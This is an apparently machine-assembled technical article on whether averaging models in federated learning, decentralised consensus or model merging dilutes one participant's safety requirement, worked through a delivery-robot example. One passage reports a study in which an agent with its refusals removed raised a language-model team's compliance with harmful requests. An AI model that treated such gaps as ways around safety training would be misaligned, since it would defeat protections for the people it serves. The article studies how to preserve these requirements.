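# Does averaging models dilute a minority participant's safety requirements?

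## What is averaged, and what would count as dilution?

A machine-learning model can be treated as a long list of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts until the model does its task well. Several parties can build one model together without pooling their data through parameter averaging. Each party trains its own copy of the model, and the combined model takes the mean of each parameter across all the copies. Hospitals use this method to learn from one another's patients, and language-model developers use it to combine several specialised models into one. An *agent* is a participant that trains a copy and sends it for averaging. When a central server does the averaging, agents are usually called *clients*.

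One participant may need the shared model to meet a safety requirement that the others lack, such as a speed limit or a kind of request it must refuse. A mean gives every participant's copy of the model some weight but lets none override the others, so averaging could weaken that requirement. To tell when it does, we need to know what the system averages, what kind of requirement is at stake, and how to measure any weakening.

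### Three settings

Federated averaging, or FedAvg, comes from McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, who worked at Google and wanted to train models on data that stays on people's phones. In each round a server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current model. Each client trains it on its own data for a number of local steps and returns the result. The server then computes

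new model = (n₁/n) · w₁ + (n₂/n) · w₂ + … + (n_K/n) · w_K

where w_k is the model that client k returns, n_k is the number of training examples that client k holds, and n is the total over all K clients. A client with one per cent of the examples supplies one per cent of the mean. Since some clients sit out each round, Gafni, Shlezinger and colleagues (2021), in *Federated Learning*, scale up the weights of those that take part, so that the weights add up to one on average over the rounds.

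Four American cancer centres are piloting this kind of training. According to Fred Hutch (2026), one of the four, each centre trains a model on roughly 70% of its own de-identified records and sends the weights to a central location, which merges them and returns the updated model for another round. Dana-Farber, another member, reports eight projects and records from over a million patients. Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, was the standard example for years, but *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a replacement in which phones upload encrypted training data and programs in sealed server hardware do the training, instead of each phone training its own copy of the model.

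The second setting has no server. Agents form a network, and in a consensus step each agent replaces its parameters with a weighted mean of its own and its neighbours'. Bolliger, Zauter and Ziegler (2025), in *Fully-Decentralized MADDPG with Networked Agents*, use this step for agents that learn by trial and error in a shared environment. These agents exchange their critics, which are networks that estimate how much reward an action will bring. A table sets the weight each agent gives to its own critic and to every other agent's. The agents all learn alone if each gives itself weight one, and they end up with the same critic if all the weights are equal.

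Current work applies the idea, so far in experiments, to training language models over slow connections. In *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, Hewa Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to about a billion parameters on workers that take many local steps and then average. In one variant, each worker averages only with a randomly chosen partner. *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (2026) argues that one or two neighbours per exchange are enough, and *SPICE* (2026) cuts the traffic further by sending only part of the parameters. All workers in *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* minimise the same loss, so the results show whether the workers' copies of the model stay similar and how well the model learns, but not what happens to a worker with a different aim.

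Model merging is the one-off case. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, define it as combining the parameters of several trained networks into one without additional training. Cohere built a commercial model this way, described in its technical report *Command A* (2025). Separate teams trained six expert models, one of them for safety, from a common starting model. Cohere took a weighted mean of the six, trained six new experts from the result, averaged again, and finished with a further round of ordinary training. The developers chose the weights by hand and by search, without regard to how much data each expert was trained on. Because the weights must add up to one, raising the safety expert's share lowers the share of at least one other expert. Merging is also routinely used for smaller gains. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026) reports document-retrieval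 models that are weighted means of four or eight others and are 0.8 to 1.5% more accurate than the best single model in the mix.

### Parameters, gradients, rewards and multipliers

All three settings average parameters. Other systems average gradients, rewards or multipliers, and a finding about one of these may not hold for another.

A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the parameters would raise an agent's loss fastest, where the loss is a number measuring how badly the model does at that agent's task. Training moves the parameters in the opposite direction. If every client takes exactly one step from the same model, averaging gradients and averaging parameters give the same result, as McMahan and colleagues point out. The server can subtract the mean gradient, or each client can subtract its own gradient and the server can then average the resulting parameters. From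 the second step on, the two methods give different results because each client computes its gradient at different parameters. Gafni and colleagues describe a scale with averaging after every step at one end and one-shot averaging, where clients finish training and average once, at the other. Merging is at the one-shot end. An experiment with gradient averaging therefore provides little evidence about a merged language model, in which no agent's loss can influence the parameters after they are averaged (the next section calculates how much this matters).

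Even in one system the two averages do different jobs. Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues let workers mix their parameters and, separately, mix their latest updates. Under simplifying assumptions they bound the expected squared distance between two workers' copies by a quantity proportional to

1 + ρ₂ / (1 − ρ₁)

where ρ₁ describes the mixing of parameters and ρ₂ the mixing of updates; 0 stands for a perfect average and 1 for none. With perfect parameter mixing, dropping the mixing of updates altogether only raises this factor to 2. If parameter mixing fades out while the mixing of updates stays imperfect, the bound grows without limit. Averaged updates leave old differences between the copies in place, whereas averaged parameters wipe them out. For a worker with an unusual requirement those old differences may be exactly what it needs to keep.

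Averaging rewards changes the goal before any training starts. Suppose that breaking a rule gives nine agents a reward of 1 each and the tenth a reward of −100. The mean reward is −9.1, so a policy that maximises the mean will keep the rule, although nine of the ten agents would gain by breaking it. One agent's penalty can therefore outweigh the other agents' gains if it is large enough. Bolliger and colleagues' agents average only their critics and do not share their rewards.

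A multiplier is the weight of the penalty for breaking a limit, and it rises for as long as the limit stays broken. If ten agents average their multipliers and nine of them have no limit to enforce, the shared multiplier is a tenth of what the tenth agent would set alone. Unlike a fixed weight, however, it can keep rising (discussed in a later section on hard limits).

Such extra variables made a large difference in one recent experiment. In *Train Locally, Learn Together*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) linked four language-model agents into a team, gave one of them a version of the model with its refusals removed, and trained the whole team for safety, each agent on its own copy of a small set of added parameters. They then measured how often the team complied with harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test. When the agents formed a chain, the rate was 42.8% before training, 41.5%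 when each agent trained alone, and 42.1% when the agents also averaged their parameters. It fell to 25.2% when each agent also kept a running total of the difference between its copy and the mean and corrected for it in later training. Central training reached 25.8%. In a team with a hierarchical layout, the rate was 52.8% before training, 34.6% when each agent trained alone, 37.1% with averaging, and 26.4% with the running totals, slightly above the 25.2% of central training. The running totals are mathematically multipliers, but they penalize disagreement between copies rather than harm, so the experiment cannot show that a multiplier attached to one agent's safety limit would work.

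### Ten robots and two kinds of requirement

In a small example, ten delivery robots share a model with one parameter, a speed setting between 0 and 1. The best setting for nine of them is 1, but the tenth works near a school and needs a setting of at most 0.2.

"Needs" can express a preference or a hard limit. If it is a preference, the tenth robot's loss rises as the speed goes above 0.2, and a designer may trade that loss against the other nine's gains. A hard limit must hold whatever the others would gain by breaking it. The choice affects whether the robots are in conflict at all. Sattler, Müller and Samek (2019), in *Clustered Federated Learning*, call clients incongruent when no single model minimises every client's loss at once. Their example is a classifier of attractive faces, where half the clients find glasses attractive and the other half do not. Training then settles where the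 clients' weighted gradients cancel, although each client could still lower its own loss by moving away from that point. The robots are incongruent in this sense. Yet if 0.2 is a hard limit and the wish for 1 is a preference, every setting from 0 to 0.2 is acceptable, and the nine only lose time. Standard FedAvg has no way to specify a bound, though. Clients submit the result of minimising a loss, so a limit included as a penalty in that loss is treated as a preference, even if its owner meant it as a hard limit.

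Requirements also differ in scope. The tenth robot's operator may care only that their own robot stays below 0.2, or may hold that no robot should drive faster, since any of the ten could take a detour past the school. Letting the tenth robot keep its own setting would satisfy only the first requirement. A requirement about the whole group is also harder to check, because agents can behave worse together than alone. Chen and colleagues found that a safety-trained model, used alone, answered 59% of the harmful requests in another test, StrongReject. Four agents running that same model with different role instructions answered about 82% when they formed a chain and about 87% in the hierarchy. This increase involved no averaging or further training, and a test of single agents would have missed it.

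### Three ways to be in the minority

FedAvg weights each robot by its number of examples, so the school robot, though one of ten, doesn't necessarily supply a tenth of the mean. If it has logged half of all the deliveries, it supplies half of the mean. If it has logged one delivery in a thousand, it supplies a thousandth, which is a hundred times less than an equal share. In McMahan and colleagues' version, a client with less data also has less opportunity to move its copy of the model before the average, because each client passes over its whole dataset a fixed number of times per round. With batches of ten examples, a client holding 1,000 takes 100 local steps per pass and a client holding 50 takes five.

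Some clients are never included in the average. Daly and colleagues report that under Gboard's old system, only 8.5 million of 35.5 million available phones (23.9%) contributed to a Japanese language model over 38 days of training. Phones that were available more often, or at unpopular hours, were more likely to be selected. McMahan and colleagues had already warned that availability can correlate with the data on a phone, since speakers of American and British English are likely to plug in their phones at different times. A group can therefore be a minority in the average even if it isn't one in the population.

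In a network without a server, an agent's influence on the average depends on its position. Bolliger and colleagues require only that the weights each agent gives to itself and its neighbours add up to one. The weights an agent receives from the others need not add up to the same total for every agent, so an agent at the edge that others give little weight can have little effect, however large its dataset. In their experiments with one agent against a team, the lone agent neither receives critics from the others nor shares its own. Designers can prevent such inequality by making the weights between any two workers the same in both directions, as Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues do, so that every worker counts equally over many exchanges.

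### A measure of dilution

Dilution occurs when the averaged model fails a requirement that the agent's own model met, because the other agents outweigh it. To measure it, let V be the amount by which a model breaks the requirement. For a hard limit, V is the excess over the bound, and zero if there is none. For a preference, V is the agent's loss on its own test data. One then needs V for three models: the averaged one, the one the agent trained by itself, and one that somebody trained centrally on everyone's requirements together. The total damage splits into two parts:

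V(averaged) − V(own) = [V(averaged) − V(central)] + [V(central) − V(own)]

The first bracket is what the averaging adds. The second is the disadvantage of sharing a single model with others who need something else, which no method of training that model can avoid.

The comparison depends largely on how central training handles the requirement. If it only pools the data, it minimises the same weighted sum of losses that FedAvg aims to minimise, so a client with one per cent of the examples still gets one per cent of the weight. The first bracket may then be close to zero even though both models fail the requirement badly, and the objective is the cause. If central training instead enforces the limit as a constraint, the central model meets it wherever that is possible, and the whole violation counts as an effect of averaging.

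Studies of federated learning often report this kind of comparison, though not for this purpose. In *Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE*, Roth, Tickoo and colleagues (2026) simulated five banks with 200,000 synthetic transactions each and a different mix of fraud types at each bank. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines frauds caught with false alarms avoided, models that the banks trained alone scored 0.643, FedAvg 0.903 and central training 0.925. Averaging therefore worked very well for the average bank, but these scores are means over all banks and all fraud types. They mark down a bank's own model for missing frauds it had never seen, and they could hide a bank becoming worse at catching the one fraud it most fears. To measure dilution, a study would have to test each agent's own requirement and report the results for each agent separately.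 The cancer centres plan to try the shared model on the 30% of records that each centre holds back, which would supply the data for such a test.

An average can fail even when no agent outweighs another, so the word "because" in the definition needs a separate check. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition networks on separate samples of 600 images from the same collection. The average of the two networks was better than both when they had started from the same random numbers, but far worse than either when they had started from different ones. Song and Zheng explain that a network's internal units can be reordered without changing what it computes, so two networks trained from different starts may store the same skill in different places, and averaging then scrambles it. A safety requirement that *every* agent shared could be lost in that way. To see which expert was damaging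 the others' performance, Cohere's developers repeated the merge with one expert left out at a time. The same test helps to distinguish dilution from scrambling. If a minority's requirement comes back when a particular agent is left out of the average, that agent's influence probably caused the loss.

For the robots, V is the speed setting minus 0.2, or zero if the setting is 0.2 or less. The tenth robot's own model scores zero. The shared model's score depends on how steeply each robot's loss rises away from its best setting, how much data each robot has logged, and how many local steps the robots take before averaging. These details are not yet specified.

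## How much does one agent's requirement count in an average?

Suppose the ten delivery robots have each finished training alone, and nine copies of the model have a speed setting of 1 while the tenth has 0.2. With equal weights, the mean is (9 × 1 + 0.2) / 10 = 0.92. The tenth copy lowers the shared speed by only 0.08, and the shared model exceeds the school limit of 0.2 by 0.72.

Giving the tenth copy extra weight is a poor remedy. If it has a share p of the weight and the other nine split the rest, the mean is 1 − 0.8p, which falls to 0.2 only when p is 1. The operator could leave a margin by submitting 0 instead of 0.2, but the tenth copy would still need 80% of the weight to bring the mean down to 0.2. With a tenth of the weight, it would have to submit −7, and a speed can't be negative. A later section covers participants who exaggerate on purpose.

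Averaging is always safe if every model that goes into the average meets the same convex safety limit, whatever the weights. A set of models is convex if, for any two models in the set, every model on the straight line between them is also in the set. The speeds from 0 to 0.2, for example, form a convex set. The same holds for repeated averaging in a network. *Stochastic Broadcast Control of Multi-Agent Swarms* (2016) proves that the value agents finally agree on lies in the convex hull of their starting values, which is the smallest convex set that contains them all. But if any model breaks the limit, the average can break it too. With nine robots at 1 and one at 0.2, the hull runs from 0.2 to 1, and only 0.2 is acceptable.

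Whether an average meets a limit also depends on the limit's shape. If the robots shake dangerously at speeds between 0.4 and 0.6, settings of 0.3 and 0.7 both avoid that range, but their mean, 0.5, falls inside it. A maximum or minimum on a single parameter doesn't have this problem because the allowed values form a convex set, so the average of allowed values is also allowed. The weights that make a neural network follow a rule, such as refusing a kind of request, may not form a convex set, so the averaged model may break the rule even if every participant's model follows it.

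### Influence in a network

In a network without a server, an agent's weight in the final result depends on the whole table of weights that the agents give one another. Call this table W, where W_ij is the weight that agent i gives to agent j's copy and each row adds up to one. In a connected network where every agent keeps some weight on its own copy, repeated consensus steps bring all the agents to the same value:

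final value = π₁x₁ + π₂x₂ + … + πₙxₙ

Here x_i is agent i's starting value and π_i is its influence. The influences add up to one, and each satisfies

π_j = π₁W₁ⱼ + π₂W₂ⱼ + … + πₙWₙⱼ

An agent's influence is therefore the sum of the weights it receives, each multiplied by the giver's own influence. The list of influences is the left eigenvector of W for the eigenvalue 1. If the columns of W also add up to one, W is doubly stochastic and every agent has influence 1/n. *Convergence Speed in Distributed Consensus and Control* points out that influence is equal only if W is doubly stochastic.

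Take three agents with these weights:

| | Weight on agent 1 | Weight on agent 2 | Weight on agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Agent 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Agent 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The third column adds up to only 0.4. The equation for agent 3 is π₃ = 0.1(π₁ + π₂) + 0.2π₃. Since π₁ + π₂ = 1 − π₃, its influence is 1/9, or about 0.11, compared with 0.33 for an equal share. If the first two agents start at speed 1 and the third at 0.2, all three end at about 0.91.

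If only agent 3's row changes, to (0.05, 0.05, 0.9), the others still give it 0.1 each, but its influence rises to 0.5 and the network ends at 0.6. Agent 3 gains influence by giving less weight to the others. In general, if each of the others gives an agent weight a, and that agent gives the others weight b in total, its influence is a / (a + b). An agent that gives the others no weight has influence 1, so the network ends at its value.

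A stubborn agent can thus impose a safety limit on everyone, which no single client can do in a server's plain mean. It could impose a dangerous setting in the same way. Stubbornness also slows agreement. The gap between agent 3 and the others is multiplied by 1 − a − b at each step, which is 0.1 with the original table and 0.8 with the stubborn row. Closing 99% of the gap takes two steps in the original network and 21 in the stubborn one.

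An agent's position in the network can affect its influence as much as its stubbornness does. In one of the models in *Stochastic Broadcast Control of Multi-Agent Swarms*, each agent moves towards the average of its neighbours, and its influence is proportional to how many neighbours it has. Suppose ten robots are arranged in a star, with one at the centre and nine that communicate only with it. The centre has nine neighbours and each outer robot has one, so the centre has half the influence and each outer robot has an eighteenth. The fleet ends at 0.6 if the school robot is at the centre and at 0.96 if it is on the edge.

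A designer who knows each agent's influence π_i can correct for it. *Convergence Speed in Distributed Consensus and Control* considers a central designer who computes every π_i in advance and sends each agent the value of nπ_i. If each agent divides its starting value by that number, the network settles on the plain mean. Designers can also make influence unequal on purpose. *Row-Stochastic Matrices Can Provably Outperform Doubly Stochastic Matrices in Decentralized Learning* (2025) compares two ways of giving agent i an importance λ_i. One multiplies the agent's loss by λ_i and mixes evenly, and the other leaves the losses unchanged and uses a table W in which the agent's influence is λ_i/n. Both aim at the same weighted sum of losses, so an operator who wants to favour a safety-critical agent could use either.

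So far the agents have only averaged fixed values. If they also take a gradient step between consensus steps, influence acts on their losses. *On the Distributed Optimization over Directed Networks* (2015) shows that the agents then converge to the minimum of

π₁f₁ + π₂f₂ + … + πₙfₙ

where f_i is agent i's loss. *A general framework for decentralized optimization with first-order methods* (2020) adds the mirror case, in which the columns of the table add up to one but the rows do not: the uneven weights then show up as lasting disagreement between the agents' copies.

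This makes a large difference to an agent with little influence. Suppose agents 1 and 2 have the loss (θ − 1)²/2, where θ is the speed setting, and agent 3 has the loss 91θ²/2, which is 91 times as steep. With the original table and an influence of 0.11 for agent 3, the network settles at 0.08, well inside the limit, compared with 0.91 when the finished models were averaged. An agent with little influence can still prevail if its loss is steep enough and the average takes that steepness into account.

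### How local steps discard the strength of an objection

A requirement counts fully in the average only if agents average after every step. To see why, suppose the server weights the ten robots equally and nine of them have the loss (θ − 1)²/2. A smooth loss can't impose a sharp limit at 0.2, so suppose the tenth operator expresses the requirement as a steep preference for 0, with the loss 91θ²/2. The sum of the ten losses is lowest where 9(θ − 1) + 91θ = 0, which gives θ = 0.09. A central trainer with access to all ten losses would choose that setting, which is within the limit.

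A loss with curvature h and its optimum at θ* has the gradient h(θ − θ*). One gradient step of size η leaves a distance of (1 − ηh) times the original between the agent's copy and its own optimum. After K local steps, the copy has covered the fraction

c = 1 − (1 − ηh)^K

of the way there. The shared model stops changing when the agents' movements cancel. For the robots, this means that the upward movements of the nine equal the downward movement of the tenth:

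9 · c₁ · (1 − θ) = c₉₁ · θ, so θ = 9c₁ / (9c₁ + c₉₁)

where c₁ is the fraction for curvature 1 and c₉₁ the fraction for curvature 91. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Local Adaptivity in Federated Learning*, prove the general version for any number of agents and parameters. The table works the formula out for a step size of 0.01. It is a calculated illustration, with no experiment behind it.

| Local steps between averages | Fraction covered, each of the nine | Fraction covered, the tenth | Ratio of the two | Speed at which training settles |
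|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.910 | 91 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.020 | 0.992 | 50 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.030 | 0.999 | 34 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.096 | 1.000 | 10.5 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 0.634 | 1.000 | 1.6 | 0.85 |
| Each trains to its own optimum | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |

The limit fails from the third local step on. Nobody has changed any robot's loss, data or weight in the average.

A single round starting from 0.09 shows the cause. With one local step, each of the nine agents moves up by 0.0091 and the tenth moves down by 0.0819, exactly nine times as much, so the mean does not change. With ten local steps, each of the nine moves up by 0.087, but the tenth can move down by at most 0.09 before it reaches its own optimum, and its first step already covered most of that distance. The nine agents' combined movement is now almost nine times the tenth's, and the mean rises to 0.16 in that round alone. Averaging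 finished models uses only the location of each agent's optimum and loses what the gradient includes, which is how steeply the agent's loss changes at the current model.

An agent loses by this only if its loss is steeper than the others'. If the tenth robot's loss were θ²/2, all ten copies would cover the same fraction of the way and training would settle at 0.9 for any number of local steps. Mangold, Durmus and colleagues (2024) state the general rule for small step sizes in *Refined Analysis of Federated Averaging's Bias and Federated Richardson-Romberg Extrapolation*. The shift away from the intended optimum is proportional to η(K − 1)/2 times a term that combines the differences between the agents' gradients with the differences between their curvatures. There is no shift with one local step, and none to first order in η if all the curvatures are equal. *An Operator Splitting View of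 Federated Learning* (2021) finds the same dependence on η(K − 1).

Smaller steps therefore help. With ten local steps of size 0.001 instead of 0.01, the robots settle at 0.13, back inside the limit. But each of the nine then moves only 1% of the way to its optimum between averages, so the robots need more rounds of communication, which taking several local steps was meant to reduce.

Smaller steps don't fix the problem in two common situations. The first is when agents take different numbers of steps. Wang and colleagues show that, as the step size approaches zero, each agent's loss counts in proportion to its weight in the average multiplied by its number of local steps. In the original version of FedAvg, both the weight and the number of steps grow with the amount of data, so in this limit the loss of a client with a twentieth of another's data counts only a four-hundredth as much. If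 the nine robots have logged 1,000 deliveries each and the school robot 50, weighting by data alone would put the optimum at 0.66, and the difference in steps would move it to 0.98.

Adaptive optimisers cause a similar problem. Methods such as AdaGrad and Adam, which is a standard choice for training language models, rescale each step using the gradients computed so far. Wang and colleagues analyse an idealised case in which each client's rescaling exactly cancels its own curvature. Training is then very fast, but for the robots it would settle at 0.9 however many local steps the clients take, because the rescaling has removed the steepness before the server computes the mean. Real optimisers cancel curvature only roughly. Wang and colleagues propose that each client divide out its own rescaling and step count before it sends its update. On a task of predicting tags for Stack Overflow posts,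 switching the clients from plain gradient steps to AdaGrad lowered the score from 66.39 to 65.79, and the correction raised it to 67.04. These are small differences in an average over all clients, and they don't show how a client with unusual needs fared.

When all agents share an optimum, local steps do no lasting harm, because each agent's gradient is zero there and no copy moves away from it. Pathak and Wainwright (2020), in *FedSplit*, note this exception and call it unrealistic, since clients that already agreed would have little reason to pool their training. A shared optimum is more plausible for safety requirements, because the other agents may be indifferent to the requirement instead of opposed to it. Patel, Glasgow and colleagues (2024), in *The Limits and Potentials of Local SGD for Distributed Heterogeneous Learning*, study two agents whose losses depend on different parameters.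 Neither agent changes the other's parameter, so however long they train between averages, each average moves a parameter at most half the remaining distance to its optimum.

Suppose their example had ten agents and a safety parameter that affected the loss of only one. The first average would move this parameter a tenth of the way to the value that agent needs. Each further round would close a tenth of the remaining gap, so 99% of the original gap would be closed after 44 rounds. The other agents' indifference therefore delays the requirement under repeated averaging but does not prevent it from being met. A one-off merge stops after the first tenth. Patel and colleagues note that the server can speed up convergence by multiplying the average change, and in this example a factor of ten would reach the target in one round. The same factor would ruin any parameter on which all ten agents agree,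 because it would overshoot the target by nine times the original distance.

### Speed against accuracy

Charles and Konečný (2021), in *Convergence and Accuracy Trade-Offs in Federated Learning and Meta-Learning*, argue that the shift caused by taking many local steps is a trade-off for faster training. For quadratic losses like the robots', they prove that FedAvg with several local steps is equivalent to one-step training on a different set of losses, which they call surrogates. The ratio column in the table above shows how steep the tenth robot's surrogate is relative to each of the others'. With ten local steps, it is 10.5 times as steep, instead of 91 times. A sum of losses with similar curvatures is easier to minimise, so training takes fewer rounds, but it reaches a different shared speed. To keep that speed at or below 0.2, the ratio would have to stay at 36 or more.

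Pathak and Wainwright had shown the shift in a simulation with 25 devices, each fitting a linear model with 100 parameters to 500 examples. They removed every other source of error by using exact gradients and having all devices take part in every round. Training reached the optimum with one local step but stopped short of it with 10 or 100, and more rounds did not help.

How bad can the shift be? Wang (2026), in *Faster to the Wrong Answer*, gives an exact answer for quadratic losses. The largest possible distance between the point where training settles and the intended optimum is

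ζ · (L − μχ) / (2μL√χ)

- μ and L are the lowest and highest curvatures that any agent's loss may have, here 1 and 91.
- χ is the ratio between the highest and lowest curvatures of the surrogate losses. It falls from L/μ with one local step, where the formula gives zero, to 1 when every agent trains to its own optimum.
- ζ measures disagreement: it is the root mean square of the agents' gradients at the intended optimum, where they cancel on average but are not zero individually.

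A low χ means fast training. With a well-chosen server step, each round multiplies the distance to the settling point by at most (χ − 1)/(χ + 1). For curvatures between 1 and 91 and a step size of 0.01, this guarantees a 99% reduction in distance within about 210 rounds with one local step per round, 24 rounds with ten, and three or four with a hundred.

The shift for the ten robots is almost the largest possible. Their ζ is 2.73, so with ten local steps the formula allows a shift of at most 0.374, and the actual shift, from 0.09 to 0.46, is 0.373. The robots closely resemble the group that Wang constructs to produce the largest shift, in which one steep loss has a weight of 1/(1 + χ) and one shallow loss has the rest. For χ = 10.5 the steep loss has 8.7% of the weight, close to the tenth robot's 10%. Since χ is never below 1, the steep loss in this construction never has more than half the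 weight, and the settling point always moves towards the shallow one. Local steps are thus most harmful to a minority with a strong objection.

Charles and Konečný had earlier bounded the same shift using the distance between the agents' optima instead of their gradients. With a single parameter, their bound is

D · (√(L/μ) − √χ) / (√(L/μ) + √χ)

where D is the distance between the two optima that are furthest apart, here 1. This gives 0.49 for ten local steps, somewhat above the actual 0.37. When every robot trains to its own optimum it gives 0.81, which is also the actual shift, from 0.09 to 0.90. The two bounds answer slightly different questions, and the robots nearly reach one or the other depending on how long they train.

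Wang also showed that, among methods in which every agent processes its gradients by the same fixed rule, none has a smaller worst-case shift at a given χ than ordinary local gradient steps. FedProx, a popular variant, is one of these methods. To keep clients from moving too far from the server's model, it adds a penalty to each client's loss, equal to λ/2 times the squared distance from that model. If clients solve the penalised problem exactly, an agent with curvature h covers a fraction h/(h + λ) of the way to its optimum. The robots then need a λ of about 58 to stay at or below 0.2, and each of the nine covers less than 2% of the way per round. Charles and Konečný likewise found that FedAvg, with different settings, could match any combination of speed and accuracy that FedProx offered, although FedProx does protect against a badly chosen number of steps.

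Wang assumes exact gradients and full participation. The result for local gradient steps holds only for quadratic losses, though the one for exact FedProx extends to other smooth, bowl-shaped losses. A neural network's loss is not bowl-shaped, and its curvature varies with position and direction. But Charles and Konečný found the same trade-off between accuracy and speed when they varied the clients' step size on losses that were not bowl-shaped. So the effect probably has the same direction in neural networks, although the robots' exact figures do not carry over. How far each agent's training moves the weights also matters when merging language models, as a later section explains.

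Patel (2025), in *What Makes Local Updates Effective*, proves for several classes of problem that local steps outperform more centralised training only when the agents' losses have similar curvatures. If one agent's loss is much more sharply curved than the others', local steps may be a bad choice even for a developer who cares only about the total loss.

### Correcting the drift

Some methods escape the trade-off by letting each agent keep a record of its disagreement with the group. Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2019), in *SCAFFOLD*, call the problem client drift: each client's copy drifts towards its own optimum, and the server's model follows the mean of those optima instead of the optimum of the summed loss. Their method changes the local step to

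new copy = copy − η · (own gradient − c_i + c)

where c_i is a stored estimate of client i's gradient at the server's model and c is the mean of these estimates over all clients. Subtracting c_i removes the client's usual pull, and adding c puts the group's pull in its place.

At θ = 0.09, each of the nine robots has a gradient of −0.91 and the tenth has a gradient of 8.19. These cancel, so c is zero. Once each robot has stored its own gradient as c_i, the corrected gradient at 0.09 is zero for all ten, and none of them moves, however many local steps it takes. The stored gradients give the server the information about steepness that was missing from the finished models. The running totals in Chen and colleagues' experiment with teams of language models, described above, serve much the same purpose.

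Pathak and Wainwright's own method, FedSplit, stores the disagreement in a different form. Each client keeps a private vector z_i, and the server's model x is the mean of these vectors. In each round, the client computes the point 2x − z_i, which is the mirror image of its vector on the other side of the server's model. It then minimises its own loss plus a penalty for moving away from that point, and adjusts z_i by twice the difference between the result and x. When this process comes to rest,

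z_i = x − s · (gradient of client i's loss at x)

where s is a step size. Since the mean of the z_i is x, the gradients must add up to zero, which is the condition for the intended optimum. For s = 0.01, the tenth robot's vector rests at 0.0081 and the others' at 0.0991, with a mean of 0.09. Clients need not solve their local problems perfectly. In a simulated classification task with ten clients, ten gradient steps per round were enough to follow the exact method to within a millionth.

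Both methods have drawbacks. In SCAFFOLD, clients and server exchange a second list of numbers as long as the model, which doubles the traffic in each round. Clients must also store their records from one round to the next, and Wang and colleagues note that many systems with large numbers of phones do not allow this, for reasons of privacy and engineering. A phone that takes part only once never benefits from its own record. Mangold, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients*, prove that even under good conditions SCAFFOLD removes the shift due to differences between clients but keeps a smaller one due to noise in the gradients. Adding more clients does not reduce this smaller shift.

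The more serious limitation is the objective these methods minimise. Karimireddy and colleagues minimise the average of the clients' losses, and Pathak and Wainwright minimise the sum. Drift correction can close the gap between an averaged model and a centrally trained one, but not the gap between the centrally trained model and the one the tenth robot would train alone. The setting of 0.09 is within the school's limit of 0.2 only because the curvature of the tenth robot's loss is high enough, at 91. With a curvature of 9, the tenth robot's loss would balance the other nine at 0.5, and even a perfect optimiser would return 0.5. The curvature has to be at least 36 for the optimum to stay within the limit.

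Even a curvature of 91 is enough only up to a certain fleet size. With N fast robots and one school robot, the optimum is N/(N + 91). It is 0.195 for 22 fast robots and 0.202 for 23, so the optimum exceeds the limit when the fleet grows from 23 robots to 24, even though the school's distance and the tenth operator's loss have not changed. The operator could choose a steeper loss, but would have to know how many others will join and how much they would gain from speed. A hard limit should not depend on either, which is why methods that enforce one use a multiplier or project the model back inside the limit. Pathak and Wainwright leave problems with constraints to future work.

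## Can a limit known to only one agent survive averaging?

The tenth robot can enforce its speed limit without telling the other nine what the limit is. After each average, it moves its own copy of the model back to the nearest setting it accepts, and the next average passes part of that correction on to the others. Nedić, Ozdaglar and Parrilo (2013), in *Constrained Consensus and Optimization in Multi-Agent Networks*, call this method projected consensus. In each round, agent i computes

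new copy = P_i(W_i1 · x₁ + W_i2 · x₂ + … + W_in · xₙ)

where x₁ to xₙ are the agents' copies, W is the table of weights from the previous section, and P_i is the projection onto the set of models that agent i accepts.

Nedić and colleagues prove that all the copies converge to a single model that every agent accepts. The proof requires each agent's set to be convex and include its own boundary, and all the sets to share at least one point. It also requires a connected network with doubly stochastic weights that never fade towards zero, and neighbours that keep exchanging copies at bounded intervals. If the sets share no point, the agents never reach consensus (a later section discusses incompatible limits).

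Suppose nine robots accept any speed from 0 to 1 and start at 1, while a tenth accepts only 0 to 0.2 and starts at 0.2. With equal weights, the first average is 0.92. The nine keep that speed and the tenth returns to 0.2, so the second average is 0.848. The gap between the average and 0.2 shrinks by a tenth each round and falls below 0.01 after 42 rounds. (The robot figures in this section are calculated illustrations, not experimental results.) With 99 fast robots instead of nine, the same process takes about 436 rounds. Giving the cautious robot a smaller weight therefore slows convergence to its limit but does not prevent it.

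The stubborn agent in the previous section could also bring a whole network to its own value, but it would do so even if the others had settled safely at 0.1. A robot that uses projection accepts 0.1 and corrects only speeds above its limit.

The majority can't outweigh the limit because no agent moves away from a point that all the sets share. Nedić and colleagues show that projecting onto an agent's set is the same as taking a full gradient step on a loss equal to half the squared distance from that set. The loss is zero everywhere inside the set, so a point in all the sets minimizes every agent's loss. This is the shared optimum described in the previous section.

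The general guarantee on speed is much weaker than the result for the robots, because it has to cover sets far more awkward than two intervals. With equal weights, the sum of the squared distances to the final model is multiplied by at most 1 − 1/(4R²) in each round. R is the sum of the agents' starting distances from a chosen point inside the region that all agents accept, divided by that point's distance from the region's edge. For the robots, R is 82, and the formula guarantees an excess of at most 0.01 only after about 236,000 rounds.

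### When the majority keeps pulling

So far the nine robots have had no reason to drive fast. Nedić and colleagues' second algorithm adds one: each agent averages, takes a gradient step on its own loss, and then projects. Suppose each of the nine again has the loss (θ − 1)²/2, and the tenth cares only about its limit. With a constant step size α, the nine settle at

0.2 + 8α / (1 + 9α)

| Step size | Speed at which the nine settle | Excess over the limit |
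|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| 0.001 | 0.208 | 0.008 |

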